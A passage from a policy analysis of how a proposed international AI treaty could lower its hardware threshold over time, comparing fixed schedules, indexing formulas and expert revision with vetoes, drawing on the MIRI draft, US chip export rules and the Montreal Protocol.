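MIRI imagined its agreement taking effect one to two years after it was drafted. If training efficiency tripled each year, training would by then be three to nine times as efficient. To give the same protection that 16 H100-equivalents gave in 2025, the threshold would have to start at 5.3 H100-equivalents after one year, or 1.8 after two. At Scher's rate of 20x a year, it would have to start below one.

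Once the agreement is in force, the draft relies on its research restrictions to slow further gains. Scher and colleagues say these would prohibit research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the treaty harder to verify. Inspectors would interview researchers and encourage insiders to report violations. The restrictions are meant to lower g in the formula, which would have to be very close to 1. If they cut progress from 3x to 1.7x a year, the threshold would still reach one H100-equivalent in about five years. At 1.1x it would take 29 years. To keep the threshold to one halving in ten years, efficiency could grow by no more than about 7 per cent a year.

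The limits on training might also help slow research. Developers need large experiments to discover which methods work at scale, and a ban on large runs would rule out the biggest of these experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used 90 per cent of its research and development computation in 2024 for experiments and 10 per cent for final training runs. Gundlach and colleagues argue that if most gains appear only at large scale, limits on computation could substantially slow algorithmic progress.

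Cunningham and colleagues give a deliberately extreme example in which capability equals min(A, T) × T, where T is the amount of training computation and A is the quality of the algorithms. With T fixed, better algorithms raise capability until A equals T and add nothing after that. If training worked this way, better algorithms would eventually stop weakening the protection from a fixed hardware threshold, and the parties could stop tightening it.

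The gains may not stop so neatly. Ho points out that AI became more capable in the year before his article without much growth in training computation, and thinks better data is the more likely explanation. He also finds it hard to believe that algorithms alone made training a million times more efficient between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, as six years of 10x annual gains would imply, because the two models' designs are not that different. If most of the progress comes from data, restrictions on algorithm research would miss a large part of it. MIRI says its agreement would also limit data improvements, but only to some extent.

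AI systems could also do some of the prohibited research. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that AI progress would start to accelerate, even with no growth in researchers or computation, if each one-point rise on Epoch's index of AI capabilities made AI research at least 15 per cent more productive. Their rough estimate for recent models is 9 per cent, based on Anthropic staff's reports of how much faster they work with AI. Cunningham and colleagues consider those reports exaggerated, but they also think the effect is growing. MIRI worries that the restrictions would be harder to verify if models able to do AI research became widespread.

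Nobody has measured g under such restrictions, because no government has imposed them. All existing estimates come from years when developers were free to look for better methods and the computation used to train notable models grew about fourfold a year. A treaty would change both conditions at once, and the existing data are not enough to separate their effects.

Measuring g would still be hard after the treaty took effect. Researchers estimate it from models whose test scores, release dates and training computation they know, and people doing illegal research would publish none of these. Inspectors could measure efficiency in monitored runs, but developers there are allowed to use only approved methods, so the figure should stay low even if others are making rapid progress in secret. MIRI suggests that solid predictions might become possible once a halt is under way and progress has visibly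 stalled. Those predictions would cover what developers can do with approved methods, but the hardware threshold has to hold against owners of unmonitored clusters, who might be using better methods.

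## Can the changes be scheduled in advance?

Since training efficiency is hard to measure, negotiators could decide at the outset how far the threshold will fall. The treaty would list future thresholds and when each takes effect. A simple schedule might start at 16 H100-equivalents and halve every year, reaching 1 after four years.

Owners could use such a list to plan. A university with ten H100s would know a year ahead that its cluster will come under the treaty, and could arrange space in a declared facility or rent computing power instead. Inspectors could hire and train staff before each date.

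A schedule also removes the need for further votes. In the MIRI draft, the United States or China can block any change, so either can keep the old threshold by refusing. Under a schedule, the next cut happens by default, and a government that dislikes it must persuade the others to amend the treaty. Otherwise it can only leave, which is more drastic than stalling.

Fixed dates help evaders too. An owner who knows that inspections of small clusters start in June can finish a forbidden training run or split up the cluster before then.

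### How wrong a schedule can be

Any schedule rests on a forecast of how fast training will become more efficient. To hold capability constant, the threshold after t years has to be 16/g^t, where g is the yearly gain in training efficiency. A threshold that halves every year stands at 16/2^t. Dividing the second by the first gives the error:

scheduled threshold / required threshold = (g/2)^t

The schedule is right only if efficiency doubles each year. Of the estimates in the previous section, the 2.1x from Gundlach and colleagues comes closest. The table shows the error after two years, when the scheduled threshold has fallen from 16 H100-equivalents to 4. The fourth column assumes that the parties chose 16 because a secret training run on that much hardware would need two years to produce a certain model. It shows how long the same model would take on 4 H100-equivalents two years later.

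| Actual yearly gain | Threshold required after two years | Scheduled threshold of 4 is | Length of the secret run | Time until the schedule is off by a factor of two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1x | 13.2 | 3.3 times too strict | 6.6 years | 1.2 years |
| 1.5x | 7.1 | 1.8 times too strict | 3.6 years | 2.4 years |
| 3x | 1.8 | 2.25 times too lax | 11 months | 1.7 years |
| 6x | 0.44 | 9 times too lax | 81 days | 8 months |
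| 10x | 0.16 | 25 times too lax | 29 days | 5 months |

The error compounds, so after four years the same schedule would be 5 times too lax at 3x and 81 times too lax at 6x. At any of these rates, a schedule longer than about two and a half years would be off by more than a factor of two before it ended.

The parties could lower the threshold faster to be safe. A schedule built on the 6x estimate would bring it to 0.44 H100-equivalents after two years, which is less than three RTX 5090 gaming cards. If efficiency had grown only 3x a year, this threshold would be four times stricter than necessary. If the treaty's research restrictions had held growth to 1.1x a year, it would be about 30 times stricter, and inspectors would be checking gamers' computers for almost no benefit. Drafters of a schedule therefore have to predict how well the research restrictions will work.

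Even a perfect forecast of the average rate would miss sudden jumps such as the transformer. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the computation needed for training by a factor of 7.2, which would cancel almost three yearly halvings at once. They argue that steady progress would give the parties plenty of signs that the agreement was becoming unstable, but a major invention might give very little warning.

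The time between cuts also matters. If efficiency triples each year and the threshold is cut annually to match, the threshold will be correct on the day of each cut but almost three times too high just before the next. With quarterly cuts, it would never be more than about 30 per cent too high, but owners and inspectors would have to follow four changes a year.

A schedule written in numbers of chips would also need a forecast of chip speeds, so its authors could be wrong twice.

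### Phasing in coverage at the start

A treaty can also use dates to bring existing clusters under its rules in order of size. The notes to the treaty text that accompanies Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, give an example. Owners would have to declare and centralise every data centre with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents in the first 10 days, and every one with more than 10,000 in the next 30 days. Later stages would reach smaller clusters.

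This kind of schedule depends on how quickly inspectors can work, which governments can predict much better than the future of AI research. According to the notes, locating large data centres should take days or weeks. Centralising the chips could take longer, because the declared facilities might need new buildings to hold them. Starting with the largest sites gives intelligence services time to improve their search for small ones.

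The drawback, which the notes acknowledge, is that states get more time to hide chips and set up secret data centres. The notes describe only the first two stages. If the threshold then fell to 1,000, 100 and 16 at 30-day intervals, full coverage would take 130 days. During that time, the limits on training would apply, but the hardware threshold would do little to enforce them. On the draft's assumptions, a cluster of 10,000 H100s reaches the banned level of 10^24 FLOP in 28 hours, and a cluster of 1,000 reaches it in less than 12 days.

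Intelligence services can probably find a site with 10,000 H100-equivalents even if its owner doesn't declare it, so the early stages are less risky than they appear from those numbers. Owners of smaller clusters have the most reason to hide them, and they would also get the longest notice. A treaty could reduce this problem by requiring everyone with more than 16 H100-equivalents to report at once and staging only the inspections and the moves. Some owners would lie, but inspectors could compare their reports with sales records.

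The notes cite the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 as a precedent for starting with what inspectors can check. The treaty left underground nuclear tests legal because they were hard to detect.

Scher and colleagues would also introduce the agreement in stages. Governments would begin with transparency and confidence-building measures, then add more demanding commitments until the full agreement was in place. The researchers argue that arms control has usually developed this way, and that a staged approach lets governments act before they are ready for a halt. The pace would depend on political will, so owners would not know the dates in advance. Each year of delay would also leave the starting threshold further out of date. At 3x a year, 16 H100-equivalents would after three years do the work that 432 did at the start.

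### A yearly review instead of dates

An earlier proposal, a 2023 draft treaty for a global cap on computation, has no schedule for changing its limits. It would prohibit AI systems trained with more than 10^24 FLOP and regulate those trained with more than 10^21, counted in 32-bit operations. States would also report large concentrations of advanced hardware, but the draft sets no size threshold for this.

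The 2023 draft acknowledges that its limits will become outdated as better algorithms and other improvements, including new ways of prompting a finished model, reduce the computation needed for dangerous AI. It calls for a conference in Geneva at least once a year to review the upper limit. A future international agency would take over adjusting both limits. The draft gives no formula for these adjustments, sets no default if the conference fails to agree, and does not restrict research into better algorithms.

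If no change takes effect by default, a government that wants to keep the old limit can prolong the discussion while the limit goes out of date. MIRI's 2025 draft also set its ban at 10^24 FLOP. If the compute needed to reach a given capability falls threefold each year, a limit of 10^24 FLOP set in 2023 would have had to drop to about 10^23 by 2025 to hold capability at the same level.

### The US AI Diffusion Rule

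The United States briefly had a schedule that set limits on AI hardware by date. In January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which controlled exports of advanced chips to nearly the whole world. Its limits, measured in total processing performance (TPP), covered all the chips a foreign country or company could accumulate, so they were far larger than a threshold for a single cluster.

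According to AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), an unofficial copy of the rule, a company that passed US security vetting could build data centres in a foreign country up to a limit that rose every quarter. The limit began at 633 million TPP in early 2025, or about 40,000 H100-equivalents. It rose by 20,000 H100-equivalents a quarter for a year, then by 50,000 a quarter, and reached 320,000 in 2027, an eightfold increase in two years. The computation used to train notable models had been growing about fourfold a year, or sixteenfold in two years, so a company at the limit could expect to fall gradually behind the leading developers.

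Most countries outside a group of close allies also had a national cap on chips sold to buyers who had not been vetted. The cap was 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027 as a whole. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) described this as 50,000 advanced chips, with up to twice as many for governments that signed a security arrangement with Washington. TrendForce, a market research firm, relayed a warning from the think tank CSIS that such caps may in effect shrink as hardware improves. The national cap allowed about 50,000 H100s but would allow only about 5,600 Rubins. Both sets of chips have the same combined speed, but that speed would be a smaller share of the world's computing power each year.

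In its *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), BIS said that a three-year roadmap would give industry predictability, much as an advocate of fixed dates would argue. Even with access to US intelligence and the chip makers' own plans, BIS declined to set numbers for later years because security needs, geopolitics and the AI industry were all changing. The rule left later national caps to an annual review.

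The rule treated finished models differently, with a limit that could rise without a new decision. According to the law firm Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025), it restricted the export of weights, the internal numbers that training adjusts, for unpublished models trained with more than 10^26 operations. But it exempted any model trained with fewer operations than it would take to match the most capable published model on a set of common benchmarks. Whenever someone published a stronger model, more of the unpublished ones became free to export.

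That makes sense for an export control, because there is little point in withholding something a rival can already download. In a treaty meant to stop AI from becoming more capable, the same clause would be self-defeating, because a developer could loosen the limit for everyone by publishing a powerful model.

None of these numbers was ever tested in practice. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply, according to FR Tracker's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), which reproduces the opening of the official text. On 13 May, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule, told its officials not to enforce it and promised a replacement, according to an update to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025). The episode therefore doesn't show how owners behave under a schedule, but it does show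 that a published roadmap is of little use to them when one government can withdraw it. A treaty schedule should be more durable, because a government that abandoned it would also release its rivals from their obligations.

### The Montreal Protocol

The best example of a schedule that lasted is the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which restricts chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Its first targets included chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), then common in refrigerators and spray cans. The original text limited their production and consumption to 1986 levels from mid-1989, to 80 per cent of those levels from mid-1993, and to 50 per cent from mid-1998.

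The parties soon decided these cuts were too small. In 1990, they agreed to end CFC production and consumption by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the date for developed countries to the start of 1996, with exceptions for essential uses. Developing countries had more time, and a fund paid for by richer states helped them switch.

Two provisions made these revisions possible. Article 6 requires the parties to reassess the controls at least every four years, with advice from expert panels on the science, the environmental effects, and the technology and its costs. Article 2(9) then lets the parties adjust the cuts for any chemical already on the list. If they try and fail to reach consensus, a two-thirds majority is enough, provided that it includes a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the developed ones. The decision binds every party six months after official notification,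 without ratification. Adding a new chemical is harder, because it requires an amendment that binds only the states that ratify it.

The parties used Article 2(9) again in 2007 for hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), which industry had adopted as a less harmful substitute for CFCs. For developing countries, they moved the freeze from 2016 to 2013 and the phase-out from 2040 to 2030, with a small allowance for servicing old equipment until 2040. They also raised developed countries' required cut for 2010 from 65 to 75 per cent.

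A hardware treaty could likewise combine a schedule with a way to revise it. Changes to the threshold would take effect on the listed dates unless the parties agreed otherwise, so a deadlock would not stop them. The parties could also correct a bad forecast without renegotiating the treaty. The Montreal Protocol's first schedule for CFCs was badly wrong, and the Protocol survived because its drafters had expected to revise it.

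An AI treaty would have to adjust much faster than the Montreal Protocol does, though. If training efficiency triples every year, it grows 81-fold in the four years between Montreal assessments. Even a single adjustment takes at least a year, because the secretariat must circulate a proposal six months before the meeting that votes on it, and the result takes effect at least six months afterwards. Efficiency could triple in that time. Montreal's parties could tolerate the delay because a tonne of a given CFC does about as much damage in one year as in the next, and the ozone layer can recover from the additional damage caused by a late cut. MIRI is concerned that a single training run could have consequences nobody could reverse.

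Montreal's experts could also measure ozone and track the banned chemicals in the air. In 2018, such measurements revealed new emissions of a banned CFC, much of which researchers later traced to eastern China. Secret research into training methods leaves no comparable trace, so an expert panel on AI might not learn that its schedule was too lax until someone released a model that should have been impossible to train under the treaty's limits.

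Longer deadlines for poorer countries would also be hard to copy. A few more years of CFCs from a small economy did limited harm, but Scher and colleagues argue that a halt fails if developers in any country can continue.

The parties to the Montreal Protocol mostly had to move in one direction, toward earlier and deeper cuts. A hardware threshold may also have to rise, because cheaper chips let small owners buy enough computing power to exceed it.

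## Can the threshold follow a reference chip automatically?

A schedule commits negotiators to a forecast. They could avoid forecasting by writing a formula into the treaty that changes the threshold whenever some measured quantity changes. This is called indexing, and many governments use it to raise pensions in line with consumer prices. For a hardware threshold, the obvious quantity is the speed of a leading AI chip, since manufacturers publish it.

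### Fixed and moving reference chips

The MIRI draft already has a reference chip, the H100, but only as a unit of measurement. Sixteen H100-equivalents will be the same amount of computing power in 2035 as in 2025, even if nobody still owns an H100 by then, so a fixed reference chip doesn't adjust the threshold as chips improve.

Tying the threshold to the newest chip would update it automatically, but each faster chip would loosen it. Suppose the treaty exempted anyone with no more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's newest data-centre chips. When the B200 replaced the H100, the threshold would have risen from 16 H100-equivalents to about 36. Rubin would raise it to 65 measured by 16-bit speed, or to 142 measured by highest TPP. On the draft's assumptions, 16 B200s would reach the banned level of 10^24 FLOP in ten and a half months, compared with two years for 16 H100s.

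Better training methods call for a lower threshold, but updating the reference chip as hardware improves would raise it. If training efficiency tripled every year from 2022 to 2026, 16 H100s using 2026 methods could do the work of about 1,300 using 2022 methods. Sixteen Rubins using 2026 methods could do the work of more than 5,000 H100s using 2022 methods.

Using the best-selling chip as the reference instead of the newest would only delay the loosening of the threshold. According to *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026), by the national security think tank CNAS, American buyers moved from the H200 to more advanced chips in early 2025. A threshold tied to the best-selling chip would have more than doubled in a single step around then.

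A moving reference also gives chip makers influence over the treaty. *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), from the think tank IFP, notes that Nvidia now releases a new generation about once a year, rather than every two to three years as it used to. Each release would loosen the threshold for all of Nvidia's customers. If the treaty measured the threshold in TPP, Nvidia could loosen it further by making its chips faster at low precision.

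Drafters could reverse the formula so that the threshold falls as chips improve. But chip speed is a poor guide to training efficiency, which is growing much faster by most estimates.

### When a relative threshold makes sense

For some purposes, a threshold should move with the technology. A government that wants to stay ahead of a rival cares about the gap between them, and a fixed export limit eventually stops protecting that gap. Once the rival can make equally good chips at home, the limit does very little except reduce exporters' sales.

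A relative threshold also suits a treaty that covers only the largest clusters, perhaps because the inspectorate is small. CNAS's figures put the largest data centre at the end of 2025 at roughly 450,000 H200s, which have the same computing speed as H100s. A threshold at 1 per cent of the largest site would have been about 4,500 H100-equivalents, and it would have risen as companies built bigger sites. Universities and hobbyists would probably always stay below it. But 4,500 H100s can reach 10^24 FLOP in less than three days, so this threshold would not help enforce MIRI's training limits.

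MIRI wants to prevent AI from reaching a particular level of ability. A model capable of destroying humanity would be just as dangerous even if other developers had trained larger ones, so a threshold meant to prevent that has to follow what a given amount of hardware can do.

### The rolling technical threshold

The most developed proposal for an indexed hardware limit comes from US export policy. In a letter to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick published in August 2025, John Moolenaar, the Republican chair of the House Select Committee on China, proposed a "rolling technical threshold" (House Select Committee on China, 2025). American companies could sell China chips no more than slightly better than the best one China makes at commercial scale, and the limit would rise as Chinese chips improved.

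Moolenaar wanted Chinese companies to keep depending on American hardware without getting enough of it to catch up in AI. He argued against tying the limit to American technology, for example by selling China the fourth-best US chip or one with half the performance of the best. A half-performance limit would be 27,000 TPP with Nvidia's B300, at 54,000 TPP, as the best chip. Nvidia's Rubin would raise the limit to 70,000 TPP, enough to permit exports of the B300 itself. Moolenaar's proposed limit would not rise when an American company released a better chip.

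The limit would use four measures that BIS already applies to chips: TPP, performance density (TPP relative to the chip's area), the speed of connections between chips, and memory bandwidth. US intelligence agencies would assess China's best chip and production capacity every year, and BIS would base the limit on an assessment in which the agencies had at least medium confidence.

A limit on each chip does not stop a buyer from accumulating many chips. Moolenaar warned of "death by a thousand sub-threshold chips" and proposed a second limit that would hold China's total computing power to 10 per cent of America's, counting both imported and Chinese-made chips. He also wanted the same technical limit to apply to chips that Chinese customers use remotely through American cloud companies. The Commerce Department separately addressed remote access in a November 2026 rule, which the House Select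 Committee on China welcomed in *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026).

### The SCALE Act

In April 2026, Moolenaar turned the proposal into a bill, introducing in the U.S. Congress the *Semiconductor Controls Adjusted to Limit Exports Act* (2026), or SCALE Act, numbered H.R. 8306. It would require the Commerce Secretary to set an "AI export control threshold" within a year and revise it at least annually. The rules are more exact than those in the letter:

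- No exported chip may exceed 110 per cent of the performance of China's best qualifying chip.
- A Chinese chip qualifies only if its makers produce it steadily, in China, in sufficient volume to meet at least a quarter of annual demand from China and the other countries of concern.
- If no chip qualifies, the department denies all export applications.
- The limit cannot fall from one year to the next unless the Secretary tells Congress in writing which specific security threat requires it.
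- The department presumes denial for any export that would take the total computing power available to those countries above 5 per cent of America's, half the share in Moolenaar's letter.

The bill would not allow sales of the H200. IFP estimates that the H200 has about 32 per cent more processing power than Huawei's Ascend 910C, which it calls China's best chip, and 50 per cent more memory bandwidth. Both figures are well over the 10 per cent margin. Huawei plans to release a chip that matches the H200 in late 2027 at the earliest, so the limit would probably not reach the H200's level before then.

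The production test is harder to apply. CNAS cites two forecasts for 2026. The research firm SemiAnalysis predicts 300,000 Ascend 910Cs, while Bloomberg predicts 600,000, plus 100,000 of a newer model. If buyers in the countries of concern wanted two million such chips a year, 910C production would meet 15 per cent of demand under the lower forecast and 30 per cent under the higher one. The department would deny every application if it believed the lower forecast, but would consider exports up to 110 per cent of the 910C's performance if it believed the higher one.

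Shipment figures do not settle the matter. Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), an opinion piece by a former congressman, puts shipments of Huawei AI chips in China at 572,000 in the first half of 2026 and more than 300,000 in the same period of 2025, but names no source. Moolenaar's letter quoted a Commerce Department projection that Huawei could make at most 200,000 in all of 2025. Both 2025 figures could be true, because Huawei can ship chips that someone else made. CNAS reports that Huawei probably used a front company to obtain nearly three million chips from TSMC in Taiwan. The bill excludes chips made outside China, so officials would also have to establish where Huawei's chips were made.

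China's government could also raise this index, and so the limit on imports of American chips, by encouraging companies to mass-produce a chip that looks good on paper. IFP describes Huawei's chips as less reliable in practice than their specifications suggest, so an index based on specifications already overstates their quality.

The 5 per cent limit grows with America's computing power, which CNAS says has historically tripled each year. At that rate, the amount China could hold would grow ninefold in two years while its share stayed the same. Such a limit suits a country trying to preserve a lead, but in a treaty meant to contain what anyone can train, it would permit larger and larger training runs.

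The SCALE Act has made little visible progress. PolicySoup's bill-tracking page, *H.R. 8306 (119th) Bill Overview*, still listed it in committee with no votes in August 2026. Congress has instead advanced the AI OVERWATCH Act, which uses fixed numbers. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a House version by 42 votes to 2 in January, according to Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026). In December, leaders of both chambers agreed to attach it and two other chip bills to the annual defence bill, as Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*. The SCALE Act was not one of the three, and the defence bill had not yet passed.

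The *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026), as introduced in the U.S. Senate, would require a licence for data-centre chips at 4,800 TPP or more and put those at 21,000 or more in a stricter category. Chips first marketed after 1 January 2026 would enter the stricter category at 4,800, so a manufacturer would gain nothing by designing a new chip to fall just below 21,000. BIS would have to wait at least two years before changing these numbers, and a committee of government agencies would have to approve each change by majority vote.

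### A cap tied to American sales

The United States has adopted one limit that adjusts automatically. The January 2026 rule that opened the way for H200 exports caps shipments of each type of chip to China at half the number already bought for use in the United States. If Americans buy more of a chip, its cap rises without a new decision.

CNAS estimates that this would let China buy chips with the computing power of about 890,000 H200s. It inferred from Epoch AI's sales data that Nvidia had sold about two million H200s. AMD had sold enough of its MI325X, a comparable chip, to equal another 97,000. CNAS assumed that 85 per cent of both went to American users, then halved that total to get its estimate. The estimate is more than twice the computing power CNAS expects Chinese factories to produce in 2026.

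This estimate covers only the two chips that also fall under a 25 per cent import tariff, which the government uses to take a share of the revenue. CNAS estimates the total would be 2.3 million H200-equivalents if Washington approved every type of chip the rule newly allows. The caps add up because the rule limits each type of chip separately and sets no overall limit.

The cap for an older chip hardly rises once American buyers have switched from it to newer ones, as they have from the H200. If BIS extended the rule to chips that Americans were still buying in large numbers, the cap would grow every month. Manufacturers could also raise it deliberately by selling chips cheaply in the United States, because every two sold there would permit one more sale to China.

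CNAS describes the rule as a statement of current policy, because the administration can change it or approve exports above the cap at any time. The cap may never have limited how many chips China received. Chinese customs officials reportedly told agents in January that H200s could not enter the country, and by late 2026 Nvidia had stopped selling them under licence.

### Other quantities to follow

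A treaty could tie its threshold to something other than chips. The table shows how a threshold of 16 H100-equivalents would change over two years under each of four indices, using the growth rates given earlier.

| The threshold follows | Assumed change per year | Threshold after two years | Who measures it | Delay | Who could influence it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of the newest chip | 42% faster | 32 | Manufacturers | Almost none | Manufacturers |
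| What a fixed sum buys | 49% more computation per dollar | 36 | Analysts with sales and price data | A quarter or more | Manufacturers, and governments through tariffs |
| Largest known training run | 4 times as large | 256 | Developers and outside analysts | Until the developer discloses the run | Any developer able to train the largest model |
| Computation needed for a fixed test score | A third as much | 1.8 | Researchers who test models | Until someone trains, releases and tests a new model | Developers, through what they publish and how they prepare for tests |

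Only the last of these tightens the threshold.

A price index would mainly protect small owners. At the end of 2025, 16 H100-equivalents cost roughly $180,000. If the treaty exempted whatever that sum could buy, the threshold would reach about 115 H100-equivalents by the end of 2030, or 74 to 206 across Epoch AI's confidence interval. The index would also respond to events unrelated to safety, since a chip shortage or a new tariff would raise prices and tighten the threshold.

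The result would also depend on the number format. In 8-bit arithmetic, IFP estimates that a training cluster of H200s delivers about 70 per cent as much computation per dollar as one of B300s. If developers can use the B300's 4-bit speed, the figure drops to 20 per cent. Changing the reference chip from the H200 to the B300 would therefore raise a price-based threshold by a factor of 1.4 using 8-bit speeds, or 5 using the B300's 4-bit speed. In December 2025, IFP found no evidence that leading companies were yet training large models in a way that benefited from the 4-bit speed.

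An index based on the largest training run would suit a law that applies only to leading developers. The European Union's fixed threshold of 10^25 FLOP covers more models each year. If the threshold had instead been a tenth of the largest known run, it would have been about 5 × 10^25 FLOP when that run was 5 × 10^26, and older models would have dropped below it as developers trained larger ones. The US AI Diffusion Rule similarly tied its limit on model weights to the best published model.

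This index would not work in a treaty that bans large runs. No legal run could exceed 10^24 FLOP, so an index based on the largest legal run would stop moving. If inspectors found a larger illegal run and counted it, the violation would loosen the threshold for everyone.

The computation needed to reach a fixed score comes closest to what MIRI's treaty would have to control, but it is hard to measure. Scher's median and weighted-average estimates of how fast it falls each year come from the same models, yet after one year a threshold based on the average would be about a quarter of one based on the median.

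Developers could also distort the measurement by tuning models to the chosen test, which would tighten the threshold too much, or by concealing an efficient new method, which would leave it too loose.

A simpler test would be to choose one old model and track how little computation anyone needs to match it, as researchers have done with GPT-2. Anyone could check a claimed result by repeating the training run. But an open contest would reward research into more efficient methods, which the treaty would restrict. The treaty's own technical staff could run the test in a closed laboratory, but the governments would then have to trust results they could not freely reproduce.

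### What a workable formula needs

A treaty that indexed its threshold to training efficiency could use a short formula:

new threshold = old threshold / m

Here m is the measured gain in training efficiency since the last revision. If m is 1.3, a threshold of 16 H100-equivalents falls to 12.3.

All parties should be able to calculate m from published figures. The SCALE Act would require the Commerce Department to publish its measures of Chinese hardware, with a classified annex for whatever it cannot release. For training efficiency, the test questions would have to stay secret so that developers could not train on them, but the scores and the computation used could be public. A median is safer than an average because one unusual model, or one dishonest developer, has much less influence on the threshold. When Scher removed two unusual models from his data, the average fell but the median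 did not change.

The treaty should also limit how far the threshold can move at once. Suppose it revised the threshold every quarter and kept m between 1 and 2. A faulty measurement could then at most halve the threshold before the next measurement corrected m, although raising it back would take a separate decision. The threshold could still fall 16-fold in a year if the evidence supported it. But the limit would slow the response to real breakthroughs. By one estimate, the transformer brought a 7.2-fold gain, which would take three quarterly revisions to be fully reflected in the threshold.

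The lower limit of 1 prevents the formula from loosening the threshold. The SCALE Act, by contrast, makes its export limit hard to lower, because China's best chip will not get worse. Known training methods do not get worse either, so an apparent loss of efficiency would almost certainly be a measurement error.

The measure will sometimes fail. Models may reach top marks on the test, too few new models may appear, or a government may withhold its developers' figures. The treaty needs a default value for m in these cases. If the default were 1, the threshold would stay where it was, and any government that wanted it loose could keep it loose by withholding data. A very high default would tempt governments that wanted a tighter threshold to obstruct the measurement. A default near the expected gain would give neither side much reason to interfere. If the parties expected efficiency to triple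 each year, this default would be about 1.3 a quarter.

Under MIRI's treaty, the default might apply most of the time, because the research restrictions would leave few new models to measure. With a default of 1.3 every quarter, the formula would then work like a fixed schedule and carry the same risk of a wrong forecast. Someone would also have to decide when the measure had failed, and the governments might well disagree.

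## Can an expert body revise the threshold, and who can block it?

If drafters don't trust the forecast behind a schedule and think governments could easily distort the measurement behind an index, they can have experts revise the threshold as new evidence arrives. Scher and colleagues take this approach in the MIRI draft. Their procedure lets a technical body react immediately to a new training method, but it also lets either the United States or China keep the old threshold indefinitely.

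### The procedure in the MIRI draft

A technical body coordinates inspections and runs tests. Its head, the Director-General, serves a four-year term that can be renewed once. The Executive Council supervises the technical body, appoints the Director-General, and can recall them. The council starts with two members, the United States and China, and may add others.

A revision would usually begin with evidence, which the technical body could gather under Article XIII by testing models trained in declared runs. Its officials would compare each model's capabilities with the computation used to train it. A new model that matched older ones trained with ten times as much computation would be evidence for a lower threshold. The draft contains no formula for calculating a new threshold from these results, so the tests only inform a judgement about whether the threshold needs to change.

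The Director-General can then propose a change under Article III. If waiting would pose a security risk, the Director-General can instead change the threshold at once. An emergency change lapses after 30 days unless every member of the Executive Council agrees to approve it. The same emergency power covers the training limits and the boundaries of restricted research.

Under Article XIV, which covers larger revisions, the council can amend the main text by consensus. The other parties don't vote on amendments and may only send recommendations. All parties meet at a review conference three years after the treaty enters into force and every three years after that. The conference assesses how the treaty is working but cannot change it. If training efficiency triples each year, it grows 27-fold between conferences. Scher and colleagues chose a shorter interval than the five years in the Nuclear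 Non-Proliferation Treaty because AI changes quickly, and they say three years may still be too long.

The emergency power suits the training limits better than the hardware threshold. Inspectors at a monitored site can stop a training run the same day. A lower hardware threshold does little until owners have declared and moved their chips, and the draft gives governments 120 days to arrange this when the treaty begins. A 30-day change could lapse before any chips had moved. A month's interruption would also do little to stop a secret run that needs two years, because 16 H100s perform about 4 × 10^22 FLOP in 30 days, or 4 per cent of the banned amount.

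### What a veto protects

Scher and colleagues argue that the consensus rule helps the treaty withstand short-term pressure to relax its thresholds. If chip owners persuaded the United States to seek an increase from 16 H100-equivalents to 64, China could block it. But the same rule lets either government block a cut from 16 to 5.

Refusing a cut is the more powerful of the two, because a fixed threshold gives less protection each year. A government that wants a looser limit can therefore get one without proposing it. If training efficiency triples annually, blocking every cut for a year has the same effect as persuading the council to raise the threshold from 16 to 48, and blocking every cut for two years has the same effect as raising it to 144.

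The veto works better against pressure from faster chips. As ordinary machines approach the threshold, their owners will ask to raise it, and a single government can block the increase.

A government might block a cut to the threshold for reasons that have little to do with the evidence. It might want to spare its universities from inspections or protect a secret project. It might also agree with the cut but withhold its vote to win a concession on something else.

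Scher and colleagues still have good reasons to include vetoes. The treaty cannot work without the United States and China, and neither is likely to join if an international official can bring more of its chips under inspection without its consent. They also worry that overzealous officials could impose restrictions that inconvenience the public for little benefit. They keep the council small so that it can act quickly.

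Enlarging the council would make revision harder, because each new member could veto it. Suppose each member has a 90 per cent chance of approving a given cut, independently of the others. A council of two would approve it 81 per cent of the time, and a council of five 59 per cent of the time. These figures are only illustrative, since real governments influence each other.

### Does silence count as consent?

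The draft is unclear about whether an ordinary change takes effect if the technical body announces it and no government responds. In Article III, the Director-General "proposes" changes and the council needs consensus for its own decisions, which suggests that a change has to wait for approval. In Article XIV, however, the technical body "may change" the relevant definitions, subject to the council's veto, which suggests that a change takes effect unless a member stops it.

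The rest of the draft does not settle whether silence means consent. According to the notes to Article III, the technical body can make rapid decisions subject to a possible veto, which fits with silence meaning consent. But if it did, the emergency rule would make little sense, because a Director-General who wanted an urgent cut to last longer than 30 days could call it an ordinary change.

The draft also sets no deadline for a veto, so an owner could not be sure when a new threshold had become final. It lets council members veto the technical body's decisions without clearly exempting emergency ones, so a government could argue that it may cancel an emergency cut to the threshold on the first day.

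Governments often fail to decide because of an election, a trade dispute or an unfilled post. If a change needs approval, the old threshold stays in force during the delay. If the change stands unless someone objects, a government has to oppose it openly, and the others know whom to persuade. Drafters could make clear which rule applies by adding that a change takes effect 30 days after notice unless a council member objects in writing and gives its reasons. A member could still block the change, but only by objecting within that time.

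### How the Chemical Weapons Convention added Novichok

Scher and colleagues mention that their treaty could borrow from the Chemical Weapons Convention, which has an easier procedure for technical changes than for amendments. The convention, in force since 1997, bans chemical weapons and lists the chemicals that states must declare and open to inspection. Using any toxic chemical as a weapon is illegal, whether or not it is listed. The lists determine what inspectors monitor, much as a hardware threshold would.

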